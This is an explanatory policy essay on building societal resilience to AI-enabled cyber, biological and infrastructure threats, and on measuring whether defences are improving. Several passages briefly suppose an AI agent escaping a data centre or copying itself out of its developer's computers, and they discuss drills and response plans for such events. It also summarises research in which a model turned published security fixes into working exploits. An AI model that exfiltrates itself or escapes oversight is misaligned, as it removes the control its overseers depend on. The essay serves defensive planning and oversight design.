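The test also lets planners estimate when attackers might have the same ability. By 28 September, AISI had published other results for GPT-6 Astra, the older of the two successful models. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one could match Astra between late January and late April 2027. This estimate may be too early, because AISI cautions that past gaps do not show whether open-weight developers can match sudden jumps. Kimi K3.1 Pro did not complete AISI's hardest test network.

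### What defenders can finish in six months

Six months is long enough to put many simple protections in place, but too short for most construction, training or legislation. The examples below are based on rough judgements, and well-run organisations may do better.

| Area | Feasible in about six months | Usually takes longer |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Stock masks, rehearse an outbreak, tighten checks on DNA orders | Improve ventilation in most public buildings, develop and approve a vaccine |
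| Cybersecurity | Install available fixes, disconnect unnecessary systems, make offline backups | Replace old hospital software, train a large security workforce |
| Infrastructure | Test generators, practise manual operation | Build spare transformers, separate networks that share equipment |
| Institutions | Start incident reporting, agree who can order a shutdown | Pass and enforce a law, negotiate a treaty, regain lost public trust |

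Even the feasible measures may come too late if officials spend most of the window discussing the threat. If the window is six months and a government takes four to agree that a new capability is dangerous, a hospital has two months left to act on its warning. Governments could save time by agreeing on triggers in advance. For example, a successful attack in an AISI test could automatically release money for hospitals to improve their security.

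### Cybersecurity

AI helps defenders find flaws, but somebody still has to repair them. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, as saying that large suppliers now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The Linux project, whose software runs much of the internet, fixed over a thousand in one month.

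Suppose a hospital's technicians can test and install 40 fixes a month, but 100 arrive. After six months they are 360 behind. Doubling the staff would still leave the backlog growing by 20 a month. If the hospital also removed half its software, only 50 fixes would arrive each month, and the larger team could reduce the backlog. Organisations should therefore get rid of what they don't need before they try to repair everything. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC gave similar advice after the Zero Energy test, telling organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours.

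Speed matters because publishing a fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet sent to users. For about $1,000 in computing, the model worked out the flaw and built an attack that could have stolen files and passwords from a person who merely loaded a malicious web page. The researchers repeated this for six Firefox releases. Software makers could wait to publish a fix until users can install it, though open projects would then have to do some of their work in private.

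Attackers can also use AI more freely than defenders, as an NCSC official argues in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). One likely reason is that attackers lose little when an AI agent makes a mistake. A criminal can let an agent try a hundred ways into a network and ignore 99 failures, but a hospital that let an agent change its network as freely might shut down an operating theatre.

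In late November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness. Ordinary precautions therefore still work, and organisations that have neglected them should put them in place before buying anything more advanced.

Over several years, developers can also make software with fewer flaws. For small, critical components, they can prove mathematically that the code meets its specification and have a computer check the proof. This can rule out whole classes of error. But the proof covers only what the specification includes, and it does not help if an employee gives away a password.

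### Biology

There may be more time to build biological defences than cyber defences. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 was a few months behind leading closed models in both biology and cybersecurity. The model refused none of the biology tasks, although they required knowledge that could be used for harm. But a would-be attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, each of which takes time to acquire and gives society another chance to intervene.

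Avoidance can include DNA suppliers screening their customers and the sequences they order. Developers can also intervene earlier by leaving dangerous data out of a model's training. AISI found in October 2026 that this was effective and selective for open-weight protein models, but that further training might undo it. AISI has also tested whether AI coding agents can rebuild biological tools from published descriptions. If they can, restricting access to the original tools will give less protection.

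An outbreak could involve a disease nobody has seen before, so the most dependable defences are those that work against many diseases. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, recommends protective equipment and cleaner indoor air as well as medical treatments. Suppose each person with a new airborne disease infects three others on average. If better ventilation and filters prevent 40% of infections, and masks prevent half of the rest, each person infects:

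3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9

Cleaner air and masks together would shrink the outbreak. With only cleaner air, each infected person would infect 1.8 others, and with only masks 1.5, so the disease would keep spreading. Both measures can work before anyone has identified the disease, but people have to cooperate for long enough.

Vaccines can be far more effective than masks and building improvements, but they come later. Britain approved the first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine almost 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was very fast for a vaccine, but still nearly twice as long as a six-month window. A government that wants protection in the first weeks has to buy masks and improve buildings before anyone knows whether an attack will happen.

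### Power, water and hospitals

The NCSC expects attackers to use AI against Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. It partly blames this risk on years of "tech on the cheap" in its November news release, *Cyber chief*. States have already cut off electricity in Ukrainian cities and damaged Iranian nuclear equipment without AI. Bernardi and colleagues worry that AI could give terrorists similar abilities. A state may hold back because it fears retaliation, but a small group that is hard to identify has less to fear. Deterrence is therefore less dependable against such groups, so defence and remedy matter more.

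The Ukrainian case also shows the value of remedy. After the first attack, in December 2015, engineers restored power within hours by going to the substations and operating the switches by hand. A more automated grid might not allow this, or there might be nobody left who knew how to do it. Electricity companies can preserve this ability by keeping manual controls and regularly practising with them.

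Planners should start with the services that others depend on. Suppose every hospital in a region has fuel for three days, but engineers would need five days to restart the power grid. The region could give each hospital two more days of fuel, or have the engineers practise until they can restart the grid in three days. Extra fuel protects only the hospital that stores it, whereas a faster restart also helps water companies, shops and homes. The engineers need to talk to one another during the restart, so their radios must work without the grid.

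Bernardi and colleagues also suggest compensation schemes, which spread the financial cost of an attack. This may save a small company from bankruptcy, but it doesn't restore power or treat patients.

### Institutions that keep adapting

No fixed list of defences will stay adequate while AI keeps improving. Bernardi and colleagues therefore define resilience as the ability to repeat a cycle in which society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and checks whether it worked. Pedestrian deaths in Britain fell partly because governments introduced speed limits and safety campaigns. By contrast, society took decades to act on smoking after the dangers were well understood.

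The cycle can begin before a dangerous model exists. Companies can report very large training runs, which show where new abilities are likely to appear. Tests before release show what a model can do, and usage and incident reports show how people use it. For example, two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, expected AI that finds software flaws to spread, and funded work to strengthen infrastructure against it.

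Some institutions need a way to correct harm that has already happened. If fabricated videos mislead voters, an open investigation may restore confidence in the result, and in an extreme case a government can rerun the election. Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have rerun elections for various reasons. But officials could abuse reruns to overturn results they dislike, so a rerun requires strong evidence and a body that both sides trust.

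### Who is funding this work

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit linked to the company, has one of the largest announced programmes. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the programme, compares AI to fire and electricity, which became safe only after societies developed building codes, fire brigades and electrical standards. He writes that OpenAI's early staff thought a good outcome depended mainly on technical alignment, but he now considers alignment one part of the problem.

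The programme covers biology, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, an earlier announcement by Taylor, listed all of these areas except cybersecurity. When Zaremba described the programme, the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants. It expects to spend at least $1 billion over a year across all its programmes. Its longer-term commitment of $25 billion also covers research on curing diseases, and neither announcement specifies how much of it will go to resilience.

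In cybersecurity, the Foundation plans to help organisations that cannot afford to protect themselves as well as large companies can. This is a sensible use of charitable money, because a bank has the means and motive to buy its own defences, while a small water company may have neither.

Public research grants have been smaller. In October 2024, AISI offered researchers up to £200,000 each for work on systemic AI safety, and the following April it announced 20 awards, worth at most £4 million in total. AISI also works with the NCSC on ways for defenders to use advanced AI. Researchers can use such grants to find out which protections work, but installing those protections across a country's hospitals and power stations would need a far larger budget.

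### Resilience or nonproliferation

Nonproliferation means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for instance through licences, export controls or restrictions on open-weight models. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that governments should rely mainly on resilience instead. They doubt that any government could stop the spread of knowledge that so many people already have. They also think nonproliferation would concentrate AI in a few companies, so that a flaw in one popular model could affect everyone who depends on it.

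Phishing illustrates another part of their argument. A model asked to write a friendly email from a manager to an employee usually cannot tell whether the manager or a criminal is asking. Defenses such as email filters and requiring two people to approve each payment can use more information, and they work whichever model the criminal used.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology. If they are right, society has time to adapt. But attackers may adopt AI much faster than targets such as hospitals, because a criminal gang doesn't need a procurement process or staff training before it tries a new tool. The NCSC dates the rise in AI-assisted attacks from September, only a month after the release of GLM-5.3, and attributes it partly to cheap open models.

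Bernardi and colleagues treat restricting a capability and building resilience to it as complementary. Suppose hospitals need ten months to protect themselves against a new kind of attack, but the capability to carry it out will spread in six. They will be exposed for four months. Restrictions that delay the spread by four months would remove that exposure, but only if the hospitals use the extra time to prepare. Without any work on resilience, the restrictions would only postpone the attacks.

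Like defensive acceleration, resilience does not depend on an international agreement. Backup generators in Manchester work regardless of what AI companies in Beijing release. A country that can survive cyberattacks is also harder to threaten and can adopt useful AI with less fear of what might go wrong. Most of these measures, such as stockpiling masks, can't be used to attack other countries, so they don't alarm rivals. AI that finds software flaws is an exception, since attackers can use it too.

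### Harms that leave no time to recover

Some attacks could be over before anyone can respond. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run against Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes. At that speed, an intruder that started at six in the evening could finish before midnight, long before the return of a security team that worked only office hours. Defenders therefore need barriers that are already in place and automatic systems that are allowed to disconnect a machine without a manager's approval. False alarms will sometimes interrupt ordinary work, which most offices can tolerate more easily than an intensive care ward can.

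Other harms, such as human extinction, could be permanent. A civilization might also never recover from an organism that spread through soil, crops and wildlife. Masks would protect people from some mirror bacteria, for example, but would not protect crops. In such cases, society has to prevent the harm or stop it early. If it is doubtful that society could do either, the case for controlling the capability to cause the harm becomes much stronger.

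Success with recoverable harms could hide this gap. Suppose a country could recover from every cyberattack and power cut, but the world still faced a 0.05% chance each year of releasing an organism that nobody could stop. That danger alone would be almost five times the yearly hazard that a 10% risk budget over 1,000 years allows.

Whether to favour resilience or nonproliferation should depend on the danger. For phishing, fraud and most attacks on companies, open access to AI combined with good defences may well be better than tight control. For methods of making an unstoppable organism, governments should restrict the knowledge even if some of it will eventually leak, because each year of delay avoids a year of risk and gives scientists more time to look for a defence. Loss of control over an AI system falls between these cases, since people can recover from it only while they can still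 cut the system off.

### Where to start

Protections against permanent harm should get money and attention first, provided they have a realistic chance of working. Cleaner air and early detection of outbreaks qualify, and they also reduce ordinary illness.

After that, the order should depend partly on how long each measure takes. Suppose officials expect a dangerous capability to become widely available in 12 months. Spare transformers for the power grid might take 24 months, so officials are already a year late and should order them immediately, even though they will arrive last. Officials tend to begin instead with whatever they can finish soonest. A store of masks takes three months to assemble, so they could in theory wait nine months to begin, but they should start sooner because the forecast could be wrong and other buyers would be competing for the same supplies.

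Cheap precautions against attacks that are already happening should not have to wait for either. A hospital can make offline backups this month without delaying an order for electrical transformers. Where measures compete for the same staff, planners can compare the expected harm from each month of delay. If a month's delay would cause an expected loss of $3 million for backups and $1 million for new login software, the technicians should do the backups first.

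### Who should pay

A developer that releases a powerful model gets the revenue and the reputation, while hospitals, schools and local councils pay for the extra defences the model makes necessary. The United States has about 6,000 hospitals. If a new model forced each of them to spend $300,000 on security, the total would be $1.8 billion. If the model brought its developer and users benefits worth $1 billion, they would profit from its release, but society as a whole would be $800 million worse off. The OpenAI Foundation's $130 million would come to about $22,000 per hospital if all of it went to those hospitals.

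Some of the repairs were needed before the model existed. Horne says AI has exposed vulnerabilities that people "tolerated for far too long", and AI developers did not create most of them. Software companies sold insecure products, and many customers chose the cheapest. It would be reasonable for those companies to pay for some of the repairs.

Governments could make AI developers contribute through a levy, or make them liable for foreseeable harm. They could also require companies to give defenders early access to powerful models, as Anthropic did voluntarily. But these rules would be easiest to enforce against domestic companies with closed models. Britain might never collect a levy from a Chinese developer that gave its model away, even if that model caused most of the damage. Charging only the companies within reach could make safer products more expensive and push customers towards unprotected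 ones. To limit this effect, governments could set a lower levy for companies whose safeguards pass independent tests.

Taxpayers will probably have to cover what remains, because a hospital with no money for security stays vulnerable whoever is to blame. Some public money should go directly to the organisations with the weakest defences. Voluntary grants can help them sooner, but donors can change their priorities, and a hospital will always need new security fixes every month.

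## Checking whether a society is becoming safer

Governments that pay for defences need a way to tell whether people are becoming safer. Counting past disasters works for house fires and road accidents, but hardly at all for existential risk.

### Why a clean record proves little

People can only look back on a history in which humans survived. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that the record of the past therefore makes catastrophes that kill all observers look rarer than they are.

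Thomas (2024) disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, arguing that life's long survival is evidence that eruptions that could end all life are rare. If they were common, life would probably not have lasted this long. Thomas thinks our view of the past is more like a series of coin tosses than like fishing with a wide-meshed net, which catches only big fish and so teaches us little about small ones.

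Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use survival in this way to estimate natural risk in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. From the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, they conclude that the yearly chance of natural extinction is almost certainly below one in 14,000 and probably below one in 87,000. They also test for the bias. If extinction rates were high, most of the few species that lasted long enough to do science would have got there unusually fast, so they would see only a short past, whereas humans see a long one. In their simplest model, the bias weakens the limits by less than a factor of two.

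The dispute hardly matters for AI because, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out, they can offer no similar guarantee about dangers our ancestors never faced. By the standard they used to get one in 87,000, it would take about 22,000 years without a catastrophe to show that a constant risk was within the thousand-year budget. Powerful AI has existed for only a few years, and each new generation of models may change the risk.

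### Measuring the steps instead

Sienicki and Sienicki recommend measuring parts of the path to catastrophe. Researchers can estimate how often people detect a specified dangerous behaviour early enough to respond, how often they then stop it, and how often essential services survive or recover from a disruption. Researchers should also record false alarms.

Suppose inspectors plant a harmless program that imitates an escaping AI agent in 40 data centres, without warning the staff. In the first year, staff notice it in time at 30 centres and stop it at 24. In the second year, they notice it at 36 and stop it at 27. The share of all centres that stopped the program has risen from 60% to 68%, but among centres that noticed it in time, the share that stopped it has fallen from 80% to 75%. Money for the third year should probably go to response rather than monitoring. The overall gain is only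 three data centres, which could easily be luck.

Even after 20 successful drills out of 20, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1% would take 299 drills without a failure.

Sienicki and Sienicki accept that recovery rates from local incidents do not directly measure the chance of recovering from a civilization-scale disaster. Such measurements can show that particular defences are improving, but any estimate of existential risk depends on assumptions that nobody can test.

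### The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework

Gandhi and colleagues designed their framework to assess a whole country's readiness for AI risks. AI companies test their models before release but rarely study the places where people will use them, even though the same hacking tool may do little damage in one country and close hospitals in another.

Assessors first choose a place and a risk. They then choose indicators, or measurable stand-ins, for vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity. For a biological attack, hospital beds per person could indicate vulnerability, medicine stockpiles could indicate coping capacity, and checks on DNA orders could indicate adaptive capacity. The data can come from statistics, outside experts or questionnaires that officials fill in. The result can be a score or a label such as "high readiness".

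A company might respond to the result by making its model refuse more hacking requests in a country with weak defences, or by testing the model more thoroughly before releasing it there. A government might put money into its weakest area.

Gandhi and colleagues' framework covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological attacks. They considered including loss of control over AI, but found that the necessary definitions were still underdeveloped. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) extends the framework to AI agents.

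Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, mainly to identify practical problems, and did not attempt an overall score. The results were hard to interpret without a definition of adequate resilience or comparable data from other countries. International rankings were a poor substitute. Australia ranked second on one measure of safeguards for risky biological research, but it scored only 50% and did not require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Some of the evidence was outdated or unusual. Much of the health data came from a 2021 index, which predates ChatGPT, and one entry is a B− that the AI model Claude gave Australia's plan for chemical and biological incidents.

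### How the weights change the verdict

Suppose an invented country, Norvale, uses the framework to assess AI-assisted cyberattacks on its hospitals. It picks one indicator for each part, and higher figures are better:

| Share of hospitals that… | Part of the framework | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| do not depend on the largest cloud supplier | Vulnerability | 60% | 30% |
| restored their records within a day in a drill | Coping capacity | 45% | 50% |
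| have an approved security plan | Adaptive capacity | 40% | 85% |

An AI company will offer its strongest model in Norvale without extra restrictions if the country's weighted average is at least 50. The result depends on the weights:

| Weights for vulnerability, coping and adaptation | 2026 | 2028 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 48 | 55 | Safer, and now ready |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 52 | 47 | Less safe, and no longer ready |
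| 20%, 20%, 60% | 45 | 67 | Much safer, and now ready |

The hospitals are the same in every row. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that choosing weights is hard, especially with little data on past shocks, and want the people affected to help decide which risks matter most.

Norvale could avoid some of this difficulty by estimating the harm directly. If the largest cloud supplier failed, the worst-hit hospitals would be those that depended on it and could not restore their records within a day. If those two weaknesses are independent, 22% of hospitals (40% × 55%) have both in 2026 and 35% (70% × 50%) have both in 2028. Norvale has become less safe against this failure, however many plans it has approved. It may still have become safer against small attacks on single hospitals, where a good plan could help. Officials should therefore publish the separate indicators and try several sets of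 weights. If different weights lead to different conclusions about whether Norvale is safer, the company has no good reason to relax its restrictions.

### Indicators that reward paperwork

Norvale's third indicator is also the easiest to improve, because a hospital can get a plan approved without installing any security fixes. Something similar may have happened in Australia. In 2024 the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, placed the country in the top tier of its cybersecurity index, but only 15% of Australian government bodies followed the cybersecurity practices required of them that year. Both figures can be right, because the index mostly measures national commitments and institutions.

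Assessments of AI laws have the same limitation. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, compare seven countries and the European Union by scoring each provision in their policies. They state that they assess the written policies and do not estimate how well governments enforce them. This is a good way to find missing duties, but a country could raise its score every year without anybody becoming safer.

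Assessors can make safety indicators more reliable by measuring what people do. For example, the share of hospitals that restored their records in a surprise drill is much harder to inflate than the share with a plan for restoring them, although managers may still prepare for the drill and neglect everything else.

### Response exercises

In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through an imaginary crisis and decide what they would do. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three that RAND Europe, AISI and the Canadian institute Mila organised in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In these, 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for cyberattacks. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports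 on four runs of an American exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which players acted as a committee of the president's top security advisers. CISA, an American cyber defence agency, took part in two more with companies and foreign partners as part of its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

Exercises are good at revealing confusion about who decides what. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) cites a RAND report, based on war games about loss of control over AI, which found that governments have no common framework for analysing and responding to it. Current efforts to build resilience to AI are uneven and largely untested, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so even simple exercises should be informative.

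Officials in a tabletop exercise cannot discover that a backup generator won't start. They also know the crisis is coming, have set aside time for it, and have working phones unless the organisers decide otherwise. A country could run a harder test by calling the duty officer at three on a Sunday morning and asking for a data centre to be disconnected, then stopping just before anyone disconnects it. It would have to repeat the test after elections and reorganisations, since the people who learned from the last one may have left.

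### Response plans agreed in advance

Leading AI companies publish safety policies that commit them to stronger safeguards once their models reach certain abilities. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that these policies focus on preventing failures and neglect how companies and governments would work together after one. For example, they contain no clear response to a model that copies itself out of a company's computers but fails to improve itself.

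Other fields agree on reporting rules and severity scales in advance. International health rules require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. Nuclear agencies use a shared severity scale so that they don't have to argue over terms during an accident.

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry for AI. A public authority would keep a library of possible crises, chosen by an independent panel. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. For example, an AI company might plan to move its hospital customers to a second cloud provider if the first is attacked, while the second provider plans to stop accepting customers during any such attack. Each plan looks sensible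 alone, but together they leave the hospitals without a provider, which only someone who reads both plans would notice.

Companies have reasons not to take part. Everyone benefits from good preparation, but the company that slows down or keeps spare capacity bears the cost, and a vague plan gives its managers more freedom to decide later. Mengesha would reward good plans with access to public computing power or government contracts. Companies could also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act as promised. The bond would have to be large. If suspending a model cost $20 million a day, a planned week's suspension would cost $140 million, and a company could save money by forfeiting a $50 million bond instead.

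Mengesha recognises that firms might file impressive plans they have neither the means nor the intention to carry out, and that a full registry might give officials false confidence. Firms might also persuade the panel to leave out awkward scenarios. Regular exercises based on the filed plans would expose some of these problems. Mengesha thinks a basic registry needs little more than a set of scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises, so one country could start without waiting for a global agreement.

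### Pricing imaginary disasters

Insurers usually estimate risk from past losses, and AI has not yet caused a catastrophe for them to study. Terrorism posed a similar problem after the attacks of September 2001. The US government now shares extreme terrorism losses with insurers, and each year the Treasury sends them a detailed description of an imaginary attack and asks what it would cost. Carpenter and colleagues want a similar exercise for AI disasters.

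In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. Insurers receive the exact location and an assumption about how quickly the cloud service returns, then estimate property damage, disability claims and other losses. All but the smallest relevant insurers have had to respond since 2017, and at least 90% do. One modelled attack on nuclear power plants produced estimated losses of over $240 billion. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

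An AI version would make officials describe disasters in enough detail to find countermeasures. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) sets out the theory behind it, dividing catastrophes into those that have happened, those people have imagined and those nobody has thought of yet. Writing scenarios moves events out of the last group, and insurers then estimate their probability and cost. The writers and insurers should work independently, so that the author of a frightening story doesn't also decide how likely it is.

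The probability matters as much as the loss. A $240 billion disaster with a yearly chance of one in 1,000 has an expected cost of $240 million a year, but only $2.4 million if the chance is one in 100,000. The Treasury's exercise covers the size of the loss, which is easier to estimate than the probability. It has also used a new scenario each year since at least 2020, so a lower total may only mean that the disaster was milder. An AI version meant to track progress would have to repeat some scenarios.

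Carpenter and colleagues expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears, partly because insurers have money at stake. They do in the case of terrorism, where they must offer cover and pay part of the claims. But if insurers sold no cover for AI catastrophes, they would lose no money on a careless estimate. The history of cyber insurance is not very encouraging either. CSIS, a Washington think tank, estimates in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers could price the risk but couldn't make customers reduce it. CSIS recommends a federal database of AI incidents to supply the missing data on losses.

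The method works much better for a week-long cloud outage than for an existential catastrophe. Human extinction would leave nobody to file an insurance claim, and a permanent dictatorship might not damage any insured property.

### Calm years and outdated tests

A society can have fewer accidents because it has become safer, or because it has replaced frequent small failures with rare large ones. Suppose each of Norvale's 200 hospitals runs its own records system, which fails once every four years. The country has about 50 failures a year, so staff often practice working on paper. The hospitals then move to one shared system that fails only once every 20 years. The average falls to 10 hospital failures a year, and there is a 77% chance of no failures in the first five years. Ministers could truthfully report the best results on record. But when the shared system does fail, all 200 hospitals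 will lose their records at the same time, and many of their staff will never have worked without them.

Australia had a mild version of this in July 2024, when a faulty update from CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, disrupted banks, airlines, police and media at the same time and cost the country more than A$1 billion. Outage statistics from the month before would have given little warning. Officials can look for hidden dependence by counting how many essential services share a supplier, and by having a few of those services run without that supplier for a day.

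Test results can also go out of date. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into AISI's Zero Energy network, but two newer models did. A hospital that had passed a test against Sol would have learned very little about whether it could withstand the newer models. If dangerous capabilities become widely available about six months after they first appear, a yearly test could be outdated for half the year. Test reports should name the attacking model, and organisations should repeat the test when a much stronger model appears. Testing against the best closed models would show defenders what capabilities criminals may have a few months later.

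### Questions to put to a policy

These weaknesses suggest six questions for any policy that claims to advance existential security or civilizational resilience. The answers below are for the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps AI companies show they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), the code treats loss of control as a systemic risk that the companies it covers must assess and mitigate.

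| Question | Answer for the EU code |
|---|---|
| Which danger does it reduce, and at what stage? | Loss of control, among others, mostly through prevention by developers |
| What would people see if it worked? | Companies changing, restricting or delaying models because of what their assessments found |
| Who checks, and can they act? | The EU's AI Office, the European Commission and national bodies share enforcement of the act, so much depends on their staff and coordination |
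| What happens if it fails? | Hospitals and power companies would have to rely on other policies |
| Will the results hold for newer models? | Only if companies repeat the assessments as capabilities and uses change |
| Can people correct it without easily abandoning it? | The EU can amend its rules, but it has already changed the timetable for several duties on high-risk AI, and the same flexibility could delay safeguards |

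The code could therefore contribute to existential security, but it does little directly for resilience. It is still unclear whether it contributes in practice, and counting completed assessments would not settle this. The AI Office could publish how often an assessment led a company to change its plans. If that never happened, the models might all have been safe, or the assessments might have been too weak to find the problems. To find out which, outside testers could plant faults in models and count how many the companies' assessment teams find.
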